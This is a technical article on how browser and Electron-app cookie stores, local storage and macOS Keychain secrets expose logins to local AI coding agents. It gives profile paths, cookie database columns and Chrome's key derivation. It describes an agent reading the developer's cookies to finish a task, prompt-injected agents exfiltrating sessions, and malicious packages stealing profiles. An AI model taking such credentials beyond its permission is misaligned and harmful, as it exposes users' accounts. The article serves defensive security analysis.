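# Browser cookie and session stores as credentials readable by local AI agents

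## How a session cookie stands in for a password and a second factor

Web browsers use cookies to keep people logged in to websites. A cookie is a short piece of text that a website gives the browser, which sends it back with later requests. Some cookies store only a language preference, but a session cookie shows the site that the browser has already logged in to a particular account. The browser saves many session cookies in a file in the user's home directory, and anyone who obtains a valid copy of one can often use the account from another machine without a password or a second factor.

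Any program running under the user's account, including an AI coding agent, may be able to open the file where the browser stores its cookies. These agents have considerable discretion over which files they read and which commands they run on a developer's machine. How much an agent could obtain depends on the browser, the operating system and the agent's own permissions. The file is valuable because it can hold session cookies, which a site issues when a user logs in and then typically accepts in place of the password and second factor.

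### One login, step by step

When a developer signs in to the code-hosting site GitHub, the browser sends a username and password over an encrypted connection. If the account uses two-factor authentication, the site then prompts for a second proof, typically a short-lived code from a phone app. GitHub also accepts a passkey in place of both the password and the second factor. A passkey is a cryptographic key, held on a phone, laptop or security key, that signs a challenge from the site.

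After the user logs in, the server generates a random string, the session token, and sends it to the browser as a cookie. CS 161's *Cookies and Session Management*, a chapter of a university security textbook, explains that the server keeps a table of which token belongs to which user, the browser attaches the token to each later request, and the server uses it to look up the user. These later requests don't involve the password, the code or the passkey signature.

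Bingler, West and Wilander (2026), in *Cookies*, the current text of the cookie standard, define the two header lines that carry all this. The server's reply contains a `Set-Cookie` line, and the browser's later requests contain a `Cookie` line. (The standards body's steering group approved the text as a Proposed Standard in December 2025, according to IESG's *Protocol Action* (2025). In mid-November 2026 the editors' copy was still a draft.)

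### Why the site checks the second factor only once

HTTP, the web's protocol, treats each request as independent, so without something like a cookie, a site would need new proof of the user's identity for each one. Loading a single page can take dozens of requests, and a one-time code works only once. Frequent prompts can also weaken security. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people who must keep presenting credentials find workarounds, which defeats the purpose. Microsoft adds that users who type their credentials out of habit may type them into a malicious prompt.

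The site checks the second factor at login, and from then on it checks the cookie. This makes the cookie a bearer credential, a secret that works for whoever presents it. OWASP's *Session Management Cheat Sheet*, a widely used guide for web developers, treats the session identifier as temporarily equivalent to the strongest authentication method the application uses. Logging in with a hardware key instead of a password makes the login much harder to fake, but it doesn't make the resulting cookie harder to copy.

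NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define three assurance levels. The middle level requires two factors, at least one of which must resist replay, meaning that someone who records the login cannot reuse the recording. An ordinary session cookie does not resist replay, because the browser sends the same value each time. The guidelines say that "Cookies are not authenticators" but still accept them as short-term secrets for the length of a session. From here on, "replay" means presenting a copied session cookie to the website from another program or machine.

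MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes the usual form of replay, in which the attacker imports the cookie into their own browser and continues as the user. This bypasses some multi-factor protections because the session has already passed them. It also bypasses other login checks, as Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* points out. For example, GitHub may ask for extra verification when someone without a second factor signs in from an unfamiliar device, but replaying a cookie doesn't involve signing in.

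A site can still require more than a session cookie for some actions. GitHub's *Sudo mode* requires users to authenticate again before they add an SSH key (a key for connecting to the site from the command line), create an access token, authorise a third-party application or change an email address. This makes it harder to turn a borrowed session into permanent access. It protects confidentiality less, since none of those examples involves reading what is already in the account. After the user confirms, the session stays in this mode for two hours, and each further sensitive action restarts the two hours, so a copy of the cookie would presumably give the same access during that time. Sites can also monitor sessions for signs of fraud, or bind them to one device so that, where this works, having the cookie is no longer enough to use the session.

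### What the cookie's attributes protect against

A `Set-Cookie` line for a login might look like this, with a made-up name and value:

```
Set-Cookie: __Host-sid=7Qm2vX0cTz9LrB4k; Path=/; Secure; HttpOnly; SameSite=Lax; Max-Age=1209600
```

The part before the first semicolon is the cookie proper. The rest are attributes, which control how the browser handles it.

| Part of the line | What the browser does | What this guards against |
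|---|---|---|
| `__Host-sid=7Qm2…` | Stores the name and value and sends both back. Because of the `__Host-` prefix, it rejects the cookie unless the line also has `Secure` and `Path=/` and names no wider domain | Another subdomain of the same site planting a cookie under this name |
| `Path=/` | Sends the cookie with requests for any page on the host | Nothing much; the standard warns against relying on paths for security |
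| `Secure` | Sends the cookie only over encrypted connections | Someone listening on the network |
| `HttpOnly` | Hides the cookie from JavaScript running in web pages | Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets hostile script into a page |
| `SameSite=Lax` | Leaves the cookie out of most requests that other websites trigger, though not out of ordinary followed links | Cross-site request forgery, in which another site makes the browser act on the account |
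| `Max-Age=1209600` | Discards the cookie after 1,209,600 seconds, which is 14 days | A login that sits on the machine indefinitely |

The line follows NIST's advice closely. NIST requires that the cookie be sent only over encrypted connections and recommends the prefix, `HttpOnly` and a `SameSite` setting of Lax or Strict. It also calls for at least 64 bits of randomness in the secret. Sixteen random characters from a 64-character alphabet give 96 bits, which makes guessing impractical, so an attacker has to copy the value.

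Nothing in the table stops another program on the same computer from doing that. The attributes are instructions to the browser, and a program can bypass them by opening the browser's files directly. *User Profiles* (Somé, Durumeric and colleagues, 2025), a study of what browsers keep on disk, describes how Firefox and the Chromium family (Chrome, Edge and others) store cookies in a small database, with `HttpOnly` and `Secure` as columns alongside the value. MDN's *Using HTTP cookies*, a standard developer reference, warns that someone with access to the hard disk can read and modify a cookie even if it is marked `Secure`.

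Nor does it help if the server encrypts or signs the cookie's contents before sending them. Bingler and colleagues recommend doing so, but note that it does not prevent anyone from moving the cookie to another browser or replaying it later. The thief has no need to understand the string. (The browser can also encrypt the value when it writes it to disk, which is a different measure and a more relevant one. Chrome does this; Firefox stores cookie values in the clear.)

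Browser makers have traditionally considered attacks from other software on the machine to be outside their responsibility. Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* explains that attacks from programs running alongside the browser do not qualify for the company's bug bounty. In its 2024 post, Google concedes that Chrome cannot protect cookies from malware with the same level of access as the browser. Somé and colleagues argue that this approach is too lax, and that browsers should make their stored data unreadable to other applications and tie it to one machine. When they reported their findings, some vendors outlined protections, while others replied that file security is the operating system's job.

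### How long a copied cookie stays useful

The browser and the server each keep their own time limit for a session, and `Max-Age`, or the older `Expires`, sets only the browser's. The browser sends back only the cookie's name and value, so the server cannot tell from the request when the cookie was due to expire. A copy held by another program doesn't expire on that date. NIST therefore forbids sites to rely on the cookie's expiry date to enforce a timeout. The server has to keep its own record and refuse the token when the time is up.

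Since version 104, released in August 2022, Chrome has limited cookie expiry dates to 400 days ahead. Chrome for Developers explains that this is a little over 13 months, long enough for a site someone visits once a year. A site can renew the cookie on every visit, so the cap limits the time between visits, not the total length of a login. The cookie standard now recommends the same limit. Firefox already applied it to `Expires` and extended it to `Max-Age` in version 140, according to Mozilla's *Reduce to 400-days the max-age attribute value*.

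Real sessions are usually shorter than that, but they often last for weeks. Bingler and colleagues suggest two weeks as reasonable for a typical session identifier. GitHub typically marks a session for deletion after two weeks without activity, so a session used every day has no obvious end. Sessions in Google Workspace, Google's office suite for organisations, last 14 days by default. Administrators can choose "never expire", but sessions in their own console last one hour. Microsoft's Entra ID, the login service behind many corporate accounts, defaults to a rolling window of 90 days, although a password change or a disabled account ends the session early.

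NIST recommends reauthentication at least every 30 days at the lowest assurance level, every 24 hours or after one hour idle at the middle level, and every 12 hours or after 15 minutes idle at the highest. A cookie copied on Monday from a service with a 14-day session would generally still work on Friday, but under the middle level's limits it would expire by Tuesday.

"Session cookie" also has a narrower technical meaning. In browser documentation, it usually means a cookie with neither `Max-Age` nor `Expires`, which the browser drops when the browsing session ends. However, some browsers bring these cookies back when restoring the previous session's tabs, according to http.dev's *HTTP Cookies*. Chrome's 400-day cap does not apply to them. NIST would prefer bearer secrets not to survive a restart, but a site that offers to keep people signed in generally needs a cookie that does. From here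 on, "session cookie" means any cookie that proves the browser is logged in, whether or not it outlasts the browsing session.

### Programs that run as the user

A local coding agent is an AI system that reads files and runs commands on a developer's machine under the developer's user account. A language model proposes a step, such as opening a file or running the tests. A program on the machine carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one.

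Desktop operating systems grant most file access by user account. When a developer starts an agent from a terminal, the agent inherits the developer's permissions. Those permissions normally cover the browser profile, the directory where a browser keeps one user's cookies, history, saved passwords, extensions and settings. This includes the cookie store, the database file that holds the cookies. Ordinary file permissions do not distinguish between the browser that wrote the file and an agent that tries to read it.

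How much an agent can get from a cookie store depends heavily on what it can do besides read files. An agent with file-read access can read files but cannot run programs or ask system services for keys. It can read Firefox's cookie values, which are unencrypted, but from an encrypted store it may get only site names, expiry dates and encrypted values. An agent with command access can run programs with the user's permissions, and those programs may be able to ask the operating system for the decryption key, as the browser does.

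A sandbox narrows either kind of access by limiting what a process can read, write or connect to, and the operating system enforces those limits. An instruction telling the agent to stay out of the browser profile is not a sandbox, because it works only as long as the model follows it.

Even without an attack, a coding agent may open a cookie store because it misjudges how far its permission extends. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a page on an internal dashboard is broken, and the page redirects to a login screen. The agent has no login of its own, but the developer's browser does, and the agent may treat the browser's cookies as another resource for finishing the task. If the model runs on a provider's servers, any cookie value the agent reads has probably left the machine as part of the conversation.

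Prompt injection requires an attacker, but the attacker does not need access to the computer. It happens when an agent wrongly follows text in something it reads as an instruction. That text can be in a bug report, a web page or a software library's documentation. The model receives both the developer's request and this material as text, and it does not always correctly identify which one it should follow. To steal cookies this way, an attacker also needs a way to send them out, such as a web request or a comment on a public page.

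In the remaining case, the agent runs malicious code without recognising it. Installing a software package can execute code from that package with the agent's permissions. Somé and colleagues point to several reports of open-source packages that stole session cookies, saved passwords or whole browser profiles. Developers have long installed such packages by mistake, and an agent can do the same during a task with nobody watching. The model may never see a cookie during such a theft, so its good judgement about cookies doesn't prevent it. A sandbox can, if it also covers the programs the agent starts.

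## What a browser profile keeps on disk

A program running as the user can usually find the browser profile without searching, because each browser has a default location for it. Firefox's profile holds cookies, history, passwords, bookmarks, and security and device settings, according to Mozilla's *Profiles, Shmofiles*, a guide for Firefox users. Chrome's profile holds much the same data. The browsers differ in how much of this data a program can interpret after opening the files.

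### Where the profile is

These are the default locations, relative to the home directory:

| Browser | Windows | macOS | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | `AppData\Local\Google\Chrome\User Data` | `Library/Application Support/Google/Chrome` | `.config/google-chrome` |
| Edge | `AppData\Local\Microsoft\Edge\User Data` | `Library/Application Support/Microsoft Edge` | `.config/microsoft-edge` |
| Firefox | `AppData\Roaming\Mozilla\Firefox\Profiles` | `Library/Application Support/Firefox/Profiles` | `.mozilla/firefox`, or `.config/mozilla` on newer installations |
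| Safari | n/a | `Library/Safari` | n/a |

For Chrome and Edge, which are both built on Chromium, the table gives the user data directory, which can hold several profiles. According to Chromium's *User Data Directory*, each profile is a subfolder, often named `Default`. Someone who uses separate profiles for work and personal accounts therefore has two cookie stores in the same directory. The profiles keep the logins separate inside the browser, but an agent that can open one folder can normally open the other.

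Firefox puts a random string in the name of each profile folder, e.g. `8sypm4uk.default-release`. This hides little, since a program can list the directory.

Profile locations vary most on Linux. Somé and colleagues report that a browser installed through the package managers Snap or Flatpak keeps its profile under `snap` or `.var` instead. Firefox also changed its default location in version 147, according to UbuntuHandbook's *Firefox 147.0 is Out with Custom Shortcuts & XDG Directories Support* (2026). New installations use `.config/mozilla`, while existing ones stay in `.mozilla`, so a sandbox rule that blocks only `.mozilla` would miss the newer profiles. Users can also choose a different user data directory when they start Chrome.

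### The cookie database

Chrome and Firefox both store cookies in SQLite, a common format that keeps a whole database in one file. Chrome's file is called `Cookies` and Firefox's is `cookies.sqlite`. Each cookie gets one row. Chromium's source code defines 20 columns, and Mozilla's test code has a similar but shorter list for an older version of the Firefox table. If the login cookie shown earlier came from a site called `git.example`, the main columns would look like this:

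| Chrome's column | Firefox's column | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `host_key` | `host` | `git.example` |
| `name` | `name` | `__Host-sid` |
| `encrypted_value` (with `value` left empty) | `value` | Unreadable bytes in Chrome, `7Qm2vX0cTz9LrB4k` in Firefox |
| `path` | `path` | `/` |
| `expires_utc` | `expiry` | A date 14 days ahead |
| `last_access_utc` | `lastAccessed` | When the browser last used the cookie |
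| `is_secure`, `is_httponly` | `isSecure`, `isHttpOnly` | 1 and 1 |

Chrome encrypts only each cookie's value. Chromium's developers added this encryption in December 2013, on "selected operating systems". The decryption key is stored outside the cookie database, and Chrome typically relies on the operating system to protect it, for example through a key store, a service that keeps encryption keys for applications.

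An agent with file-read access can't replay Chrome's cookies from the database alone, but it can still read the site names, dates and cookie names. The site names show where the user has accounts or has at least visited, which may include a bank, a clinic or an employer's internal tools. The dates show which cookies are still current, and the cookie names often reveal which ones carry a login. This information would help someone plan a theft, and some of it is sensitive in itself.

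The file is also nearly up to date, because Chrome saves pending changes about every 30 seconds, or sooner if 512 of them build up. It also saves session cookies, which have no expiry date and which a browser is supposed to drop when the browsing session ends. Chrome marks these rows as non-persistent and deletes them the next time it starts, unless it is set to restore them. A user who closes Chrome on Friday evening may therefore leave a session cookie on disk until Monday morning. Chrome doesn't save new cookies from Incognito windows to disk.

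### Firefox and Safari

Firefox leaves cookie values unencrypted but encrypts saved passwords. It keeps the key in another file in the same profile and protects that key with a primary password, which is blank unless the user sets one. This is much weaker than Chrome's arrangement against a program that can only read files, because a copy of the profile folder includes both the passwords and the key.

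Safari stores cookies unencrypted in its own binary format and relies on macOS to keep other programs out. Since macOS Mojave in 2018, even programs running under the same user account have needed a permission called Full Disk Access to read Safari's data, which the user grants in the system settings. macOS generally doesn't protect Chrome's and Firefox's folders this way.

macOS usually decides whether a program has Full Disk Access by checking the app that started it. If a developer has given the terminal Full Disk Access, perhaps to make a backup script work, a coding agent started from that terminal has it too, which leaves Safari's cookies about as exposed as Firefox's.

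### Logins outside the cookie database

Some websites keep the login outside cookies. After the user signs in, the page's JavaScript receives a token and attaches it to later requests. It usually saves the token in local storage (a list of names and values for each site) or IndexedDB (a larger database that the browser provides to each site) so that the token survives a page reload. Firebase Authentication, a Google login service that many app developers use, keeps the user's login in IndexedDB by default.

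These tokens are bearer credentials, like session cookies, and can last longer. Firebase's main token expires after an hour, but the browser also stores a refresh token that can obtain new ones for as long as the account stays in good standing.

Both kinds of storage are inside the browser profile, and browsers have traditionally written them to disk without encryption. Chrome's cookie encryption doesn't cover them. So the common summary that Chrome's logins are encrypted and Firefox's are not is only right about cookies. For a site that keeps its token in local storage, file-read access may be enough in either browser. (A site can encrypt the token itself, but it then has to put that key somewhere as well.)

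Slack, Discord and the editor Visual Studio Code are desktop apps built with Electron, a framework that packages a web application with Chromium. Each Electron app keeps its own Chromium-style profile, including a cookie database and local storage, normally in a folder under the app's name in `Library/Application Support` on macOS, `.config` on Linux or `AppData\Roaming` on Windows.

Electron apps don't necessarily encrypt their cookies. Chromium's cookie code encrypts values only if the application supplies an encryption component, and otherwise writes them to the plain `value` column. Electron has traditionally left cookie encryption off unless the developer turns it on when building the app. Electron's safeStorage feature encrypts data with a key from the operating system, but only if the app passes the data to it. A workplace chat app may hold messages, files and, often, passwords that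 colleagues have sent each other, and blocking an agent from the browser profile doesn't protect the app's session.

### What read, write and command access achieved

Somé and colleagues carried out what they call the first systematic security study of browser profiles. They defined three attackers on the local machine, none of whom has administrator rights:

- The read attacker can read files in the profile and send them elsewhere, but can't change files or run programs. This is the position of an agent with file-read access.
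- The write attacker can also change files in the profile. An agent that edits files freely but needs approval for every command is close to this.
- The execute attacker can also run operating system commands, as an agent with command access can. The authors' main example is a malicious software package.

They give a shared Linux machine as an example of read access and write that most distributions let every user read everyone else's home directory. That seems dated, at least for Ubuntu, which has closed new home directories to other users since 2021. It matters little here, since a coding agent normally runs as the user who owns the browser profile.

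The authors then recorded which data each browser family encrypts, and which it checks for tampering. A dash means that they gave no rating.

| Data | Firefox | Chromium | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | Neither | Encrypted | – |
| Saved passwords | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted and checked |
| Extensions | Checked | Checked | – |
| Camera, microphone and similar permissions | Neither | Neither | Neither |
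| History, bookmarks and downloads | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Preferences | Neither | Checked | – |
| Trusted root certificates | Neither | Neither | – |

Extensions and root certificates matter because they control what the browser does. An extension can read pages and cookies across many sites. A root certificate identifies an authority that the browser trusts to confirm websites' identities, so an attacker who adds one and reroutes the browser's traffic can read encrypted connections.

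The next table gives the least access with which each attack succeeded. Any attacker with more access could also carry it out. A dash means the authors didn't report the attack as working.

| Attack | Firefox | Chromium | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a session | Read | Write | – |
| Reading history | Read | Read | Read |
| Reading autofill data, such as addresses | Read | Read | – |
| Stealing saved passwords | Write | Write | – |
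| Installing a malicious extension | Write | Write | – |
| Changing preferences | Write | Write | – |
| Granting a site the camera or microphone | Write | Write | Write |
| Intercepting encrypted traffic | Write | Write | – |

The first row matters most for cookies. Chromium's encryption stopped the read attacker, while Firefox had no defense. I trust some of the other cells less. The Firefox password entry seems to overstate Firefox's protection, since the key is in the same folder and the primary password is usually blank. The Safari column is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes Safari in one place as unaffected by most of the attacks and in another as affected by many of them. The paper's attacks could read Safari's history and bookmarks but couldn't decode its saved passwords or form data.

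Write access was enough to defeat Chromium's encryption because the encrypted values were not tied to the sites they belonged to. Without needing the key, an attacker who could change the database could reassign a cookie to a site they controlled, and the browser would then decrypt the cookie and send it there.

Later versions of Chrome tie a cookie's encrypted value to its site name. The change dates to August 2024, according to Chromium's source code. Before encrypting a value, the browser now puts a hash of the site's name, a fixed-length fingerprint, in front of it. When it loads the cookie, it decrypts the value and checks the hash against the site name in the row. If they don't match, it rejects the cookie and deletes the other cookies stored for that site. Version 131 added a separate error code for these failures.

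Somé and colleagues recommend nearly the same fix in their 2025 paper, so they presumably tested a version without it. They also found a similar weakness in saved passwords in both Chromium and Firefox, which a change to the cookie code does not fix.

Even with the fix, the same attacker could use write access to add a malicious extension, which can then read sessions from inside the browser. Chromium has integrity checks for extensions, but its source code leaves them off by default. Vivaldi, a Chromium-based browser whose maker claims about 3.1 million users, had not turned them on. In Chrome, the authors measured a delay before the check caught a modified extension, and it was long enough for the extension's code to run. Chromium's team reproduced the problem, but the authors knew of no fix for it.

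### Whether browsers should defend against the user's own programs

Chromium's security team has long held that browsers should not have to defend against software running as the user. The team argues in its *Chrome Security FAQ* that an attacker who can run such software can replace the browser's program files, change its configuration and read any data the user owns. No application can give a serious guarantee against that, so "all applications must trust the physically-local user". The team treats malware the same way, since it can do whatever the user can. Malicious extensions added by other software on the machine are likewise outside Chromium's threat model, the list of attacks it undertakes to resist. Microsoft's Edge team, which has a similar policy, considers the reasoning applicable to all modern browsers.

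The FAQ suggests full disk encryption, a screen lock, a separate operating system account for each person, and letting Chrome store less. Disk encryption and a screen lock don't help against an agent the user has started, because by then the disk and screen are unlocked. A separate account for the agent would help if it couldn't access the user's home directory.

When Somé and colleagues reported their findings, the replies varied:

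- Vivaldi's team considered attackers with file access to be the operating system's responsibility. They described the missing extension check as an experimental feature and said they would follow whatever Chromium decided.
- Opera rated the report as low priority, because the attacker already has access to the file system.
- Firefox's team was receptive. They had tried encryption several times before and were thinking of extending it to more of the profile. Their open questions were where to keep the keys, and how much encrypting a whole profile would slow the browser down.
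- Chromium's team kept to its position on local attackers, but it agreed to close several gaps that let websites reach profile folders.

A Chromium feature lets websites ask to read and write the user's files. In a test with 38 participants, half followed steps that could have given a malicious site access to their whole disk. Chromium has a list of folders that websites may not open, and its developers agreed to add the Firefox and Snap folders. According to Chromium's FAQ, they do not count a folder missing from the list as a security bug, because the user has to select it.

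The paper calls the browser vendors' position contradictory. Vendors say they don't defend against this attacker, but they also encrypt cookies and passwords, which would be pointless if nobody needed to be kept out. The paper concedes that a malicious package has complete power over the machine. But in the cases it cites, the packages targeted browser data, which is convenient to steal, when they could have replaced the browser itself. Making the data harder to use would at least remove the easy option.

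I think Chromium's argument is mostly right about programs that can run commands, but much less so about programs that can only read files. The FAQ treats reading the user's data as one more thing an attacker with full control can do. A coding agent may be able to read files without having full control, either because it has no command tool or because a sandbox restricts its commands. Keeping the key outside the cookie database gives real protection against such an agent, whether or not Chromium counts it as a guarantee. Safari's case also weakens the claim that nothing can be done about programs running as the same user, because an operating system can be built to tell programs apart, and browsers can use that.

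Somé and colleagues want to go further and encrypt the entire profile, with either the user's participation or a key tied to the machine. Their prototype, built with the encryption program GnuPG, asks for a key, decrypts the profile, starts the browser, and encrypts everything again when the browser closes. This would protect history, local storage and extensions along with cookies, but only while the browser is closed. Most developers have a browser open while their agent is working, so the profile would be unencrypted on disk when the agent could read it.

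The paper acknowledges this and suggests that browsers keep the decrypted profile in memory. That would stop an agent that only reads files, though it would probably require substantial redesign. Tying the key to the machine would also prevent people from moving to a new computer by copying the folder. In the meantime, the paper points security-conscious users to controls outside the browser, namely macOS folder permissions and AppArmor, a Linux security module that limits which files a program may open.

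## Chrome on macOS: a key in the Keychain

On a Mac, Chrome derives its encryption key from a random secret in the Keychain, the operating system's store for passwords and keys. Copying the browser profile yields the encrypted cookies but not the key. If a program other than Chrome asks for the secret, macOS normally shows the user a dialog and waits for an answer.

### How Chrome encrypts a cookie

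Chrome creates the secret if it looks for one and finds none. In source code from 2025, Chromium generates 16 random bytes, converts them to text and saves them in the Keychain as "Chrome Safe Storage". All of a macOS user's Chrome profiles share this one item. Other Chromium-based browsers create their own, such as "Brave Safe Storage".

When the login cookie for `git.example` arrives, Chrome takes these steps to save it:

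1. It reads the secret from the Keychain, unless it has already done so since it started.
2. It turns the secret into a 128-bit key with PBKDF2, a standard function that repeats a calculation many times to slow down guessing. Chromium (2025) uses the HMAC-SHA1 version with 1,003 rounds and a fixed salt, an extra input that is the same for every user.
3. It puts the 32-byte hash of the site's name in front of the cookie value.
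4. It encrypts the result with AES-128 in CBC mode, which works through the data in 16-byte blocks and mixes each encrypted block into the next one. The first block needs a starting input, and in a file that dates from 2014, Chromium sets this to 16 spaces.
5. It adds the label `v10`, which marks the encryption version, and writes everything to the `encrypted_value` column.

The 16-character value in the example takes up 67 bytes on disk: 3 for the label and 64 for the encrypted hash, value and padding. Cisco Talos' *Google Chrome AddGenericPassword infomation overwrite vulnerability* (2026) describes the same key derivation in Chrome 148.

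The fixed salt and 1,003 rounds hardly matter here, because the password is 128 random bits, which nobody can guess. They would be poor protection for a password chosen by a person. The fixed starting input is a minor weakness, because the same value for the same site always encrypts to the same bytes. Someone with two copies of the database could tell whether a login had changed between them, but not what it was.

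The design also means that a profile copied to another computer is mostly useless there. Brave's *Sensitive data storage* lists this as a common cause of data loss: the browser on the new machine creates a different secret and can't decrypt the old data. (The login keychain is itself a file in the home directory, and an agent may be able to copy that too. macOS encrypts the secrets in it under the user's login password, so the copy helps only someone who knows or can guess that password.)

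### Who can read the secret

Each item in the login keychain has an access control list that specifies what each program may do with it. When a program tries to read an item, macOS checks whether the list allows it. If so, macOS grants the request immediately. Otherwise, macOS prompts the user, according to Apple's *Access Control Lists*.

macOS recognises the listed programs by their code signatures. A code signature is a cryptographic seal that identifies a program's developer and no longer matches if someone alters the program. The list that Talos printed for a real Chrome item allows only Chrome and its beta, developer and canary versions to decrypt, and only if they carry Google's signature. A different program that calls itself Google Chrome would fail the check, while a normal Chrome update passes it without a prompt.

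This list comes from macOS's defaults, not from Chrome. Under those defaults, as Apple's *SecAccessCreate(_:_:_:)* describes them, the program that creates an item can read it, any program can use it to encrypt, and an attempt to change the list always prompts the user. The defaults protect the secret better against reading than against replacement. Talos reported that other programs running as the user can overwrite the secret, which puts cookies that Chrome saves afterwards at risk, but Google does not consider this a vulnerability.

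The dialog offers three choices, of which "Deny" refuses the request. "Allow", which Apple's *Allow apps to access your keychain* calls "Allow Once", permits a single read, and the next request brings up the dialog again. "Always Allow" adds the program to the list, and the program can then read the item "without any further authorization or notice from you", according to Apple's *If you’re asked for access to your keychain on Mac*.

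If the user clicks "Allow" once, a program can read Chrome's secret, keep a copy and use it on later versions of the cookie database, because Chrome doesn't routinely change the secret. According to Brave's support page, the equivalent item should normally be as old as the browser. Denying the program's next request may therefore achieve little.

The dialog also has no option to release the cookies for only one site. According to Talos, the same key protects saved passwords, payment card numbers and refresh tokens, so a developer who approves access to fix one dashboard login releases the key to all of these.

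### When the trusted program is a general-purpose tool

"Always Allow" applies to the program that made the request, which may not be the one the user has in mind. An agent or its add-on often reaches the Keychain through a general-purpose tool, such as `security` (Apple's command-line program for managing keychains) or an interpreter like Python, which runs whatever script it receives. macOS adds the tool to the list but doesn't record which task the user meant to approve, so another agent, a build script or a malicious package can later use the same tool to read the same secret without a prompt.

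In *git webkit setup asks for api.github.com keychain access four times*, Proskuryakov (2022), a developer of Safari's browser engine, WebKit, complained that a setup script that needed a GitHub token triggered four password prompts in a row. Choosing "Always Allow" would have stopped the prompts, but Proskuryakov called that option "super insecure" because it would have given any Python script access to the token.

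A program can also create the same problem without asking the user. The security company Silverfort found in *Skipping the lock* that Claude Code, Anthropic's terminal coding agent, saved its login through Apple's `security` tool. macOS therefore recorded that tool as the Keychain item's creator and trusted reader, and any program running as the user could get the login by running the tool. Anthropic's desktop app, Claude Desktop, instead ties its Keychain item to its own signature, and macOS asked for the user's password when Silverfort tried to read that item the same way.

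Anthropic first replied that access lists for individual programs add no meaningful boundary because it fully trusts programs running as the same user. This is close to Chromium's position on local attackers. Anthropic later told Silverfort that it was considering a tighter list as an additional layer of defense. The comparison with Claude Desktop supports tightening the list, since a correctly configured Keychain item at least replaces a silent read with a visible request.

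### What file access, commands and Full Disk Access add

macOS's privacy controls on folders work separately from the Keychain. Full Disk Access covers Mail and Messages as well as Safari, and a program typically needs a separate permission to read the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. Neither permission is generally needed for Chrome's and Firefox's profiles.

CodexBar, a Mac app that reads browser cookies to connect to AI services, asks for Full Disk Access only if the user wants it to read Safari's cookies. Its documentation advises Chrome and Firefox users to skip that step. To read Chrome's cookies, the app needs the secret from the Keychain instead.

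For an agent without a sandbox, the combinations work out as follows:

| The agent's access | Chrome | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-read access | Site names, cookie names, dates and encrypted values | Cookie values | Nothing |
| File-read access, started from a terminal with Full Disk Access | Site names, cookie names, dates and encrypted values | Cookie values | Cookie values |
| Command access | The same as with file-read access, plus the ability to trigger a Keychain prompt | Cookie values | Nothing |
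| Command access, after the user chose "Always Allow" for a tool the agent can run | Cookie values, with no prompt | Cookie values | Nothing |

Full Disk Access doesn't give an agent Chrome's key, and approving a Keychain request doesn't give it Safari's data. But Full Disk Access can still expose accounts through login links and one-time codes in Mail and Messages. macOS shows no dialog when the agent uses this access, which the developer may have granted to the terminal years earlier, before using agents. A developer who needs Full Disk Access for a backup script can run the agent from a second terminal app that doesn't have it.

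### How much the prompt protects in practice

Some tools for coding agents trigger the Chrome prompt in ordinary use. gstack, a collection of add-on instructions for Claude Code, includes one that imports cookies from the user's browser. The user selects which sites to import, but the Keychain request that follows is for the secret that protects the cookies for every site. According to the instructions, the first import from each browser may open a Keychain dialog, where the user should click "Allow" or "Always Allow". A web-search add-on for another coding agent can also read Chrome's cookies when the user hasn't configured an API key, so asking that agent to search the web can lead to a request for the same secret.

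The main strength of the Keychain design is that the user can see these requests. If an agent working overnight tries to read Chrome's cookies, the dialog stays on the screen and the agent can't get the key until someone answers. A developer who sees an unexpected request for "Chrome Safe Storage" can deny it and check what the agent was doing. Google's *Improving the security of Chrome cookies on Windows* (2024) compares Chrome's newer Windows encryption to the Keychain because both tie data to the identity of an application.

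How well this works depends on whether the user understands the request. The dialog names the program that asked for the key, which may be `security` rather than the agent or add-on that called it. In *security wants to access key Chrome Safe Storage in your keychain*, a post on Apple's support forum, a user describes repeated pop-ups of this kind and suspects a video downloader, whose name did not appear in the quoted message.

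Running several agents at once makes this harder. *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents* reports that fingerprint prompts from the password manager 1Password made sense when a person had just run a command, but meant little with many agents working in parallel, because the user could no longer tell which agent had asked, what it wanted or why. It describes a separate approval tool, built to show which secrets an agent is requesting and the agent's stated reason. That reason can be wrong, particularly if the agent has followed an injected instruction, but the user can compare it with the task.

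Mac users also have good reasons to approve Keychain prompts, because legitimate software produces them and often stops working properly without approval. When Brave changed how it signed its browser, macOS began asking users whether Brave could read its own secret. Sampson explains in *Why is Brave asking to use the "confidential information" in my Keychain* that refusing would have left the browser unable to read saved passwords and other profile data, and the company encouraged people to choose "Always Allow". Slack's help pages recommend either "Allow" or, "for fewer requests", "Always Allow".

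Repeated prompts push users toward "Always Allow", the broader choice. The Eclectic Light Company's *How to tackle keychain problems* (2023) describes clicking "Allow" as a common error when the user wants an app to have lasting access, because a similar request may follow almost immediately. *Claude Code Keychain Prompt Keeps Reappearing on macOS (ACL Invalidation)* (2026), a page on a personal wiki, describes a burst of requests for Claude Code's own login after a restart and also recommends "Always Allow". The dialog in that case named `security`, as it would if an agent used the same tool to ask for Chrome's secret.

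This advice is sensible for an app that needs its own data, but it trains people to give the same answer when an agent's tool requests Chrome's data. The evidence comes from help pages and individual accounts, not measurements of how often developers approve such requests. Still, approval seems especially likely during an agent's task, when the prompt looks like another step in the work the developer requested. The dialog is probably a strong defense against a program that needs to stay unnoticed, but a weaker one against an agent the user already trusts.

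Apple has a newer kind of keychain that relies less on the user's judgement. Apple's *TN3137* recommends it by default and describes the older, file-based kind, which holds Chrome's secret, as "on the road to deprecation". In the newer keychain, access depends on permissions attached to a program's signature, and a profile issued through Apple must authorise those permissions. If Chrome moved its secret there, the user could no longer give another developer's tool access by clicking "Always Allow". This would apply to tools such as gstack even when the user wants to share a login.

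Neither kind of keychain protects a session that someone uses through Chrome itself, because Chrome already has permission to read the secret.

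## Chrome on Linux: a keyring or a published key

On Linux, how well Chrome protects its cookies depends on whether the desktop runs a keyring, a background service that stores passwords and keys for other programs. If it does, Chrome stores a random secret there and derives the encryption key from it, much as it does on a Mac. Otherwise, Chrome uses a key published in Chromium's source code, so anyone with a copy of the cookie store can recover the logins.

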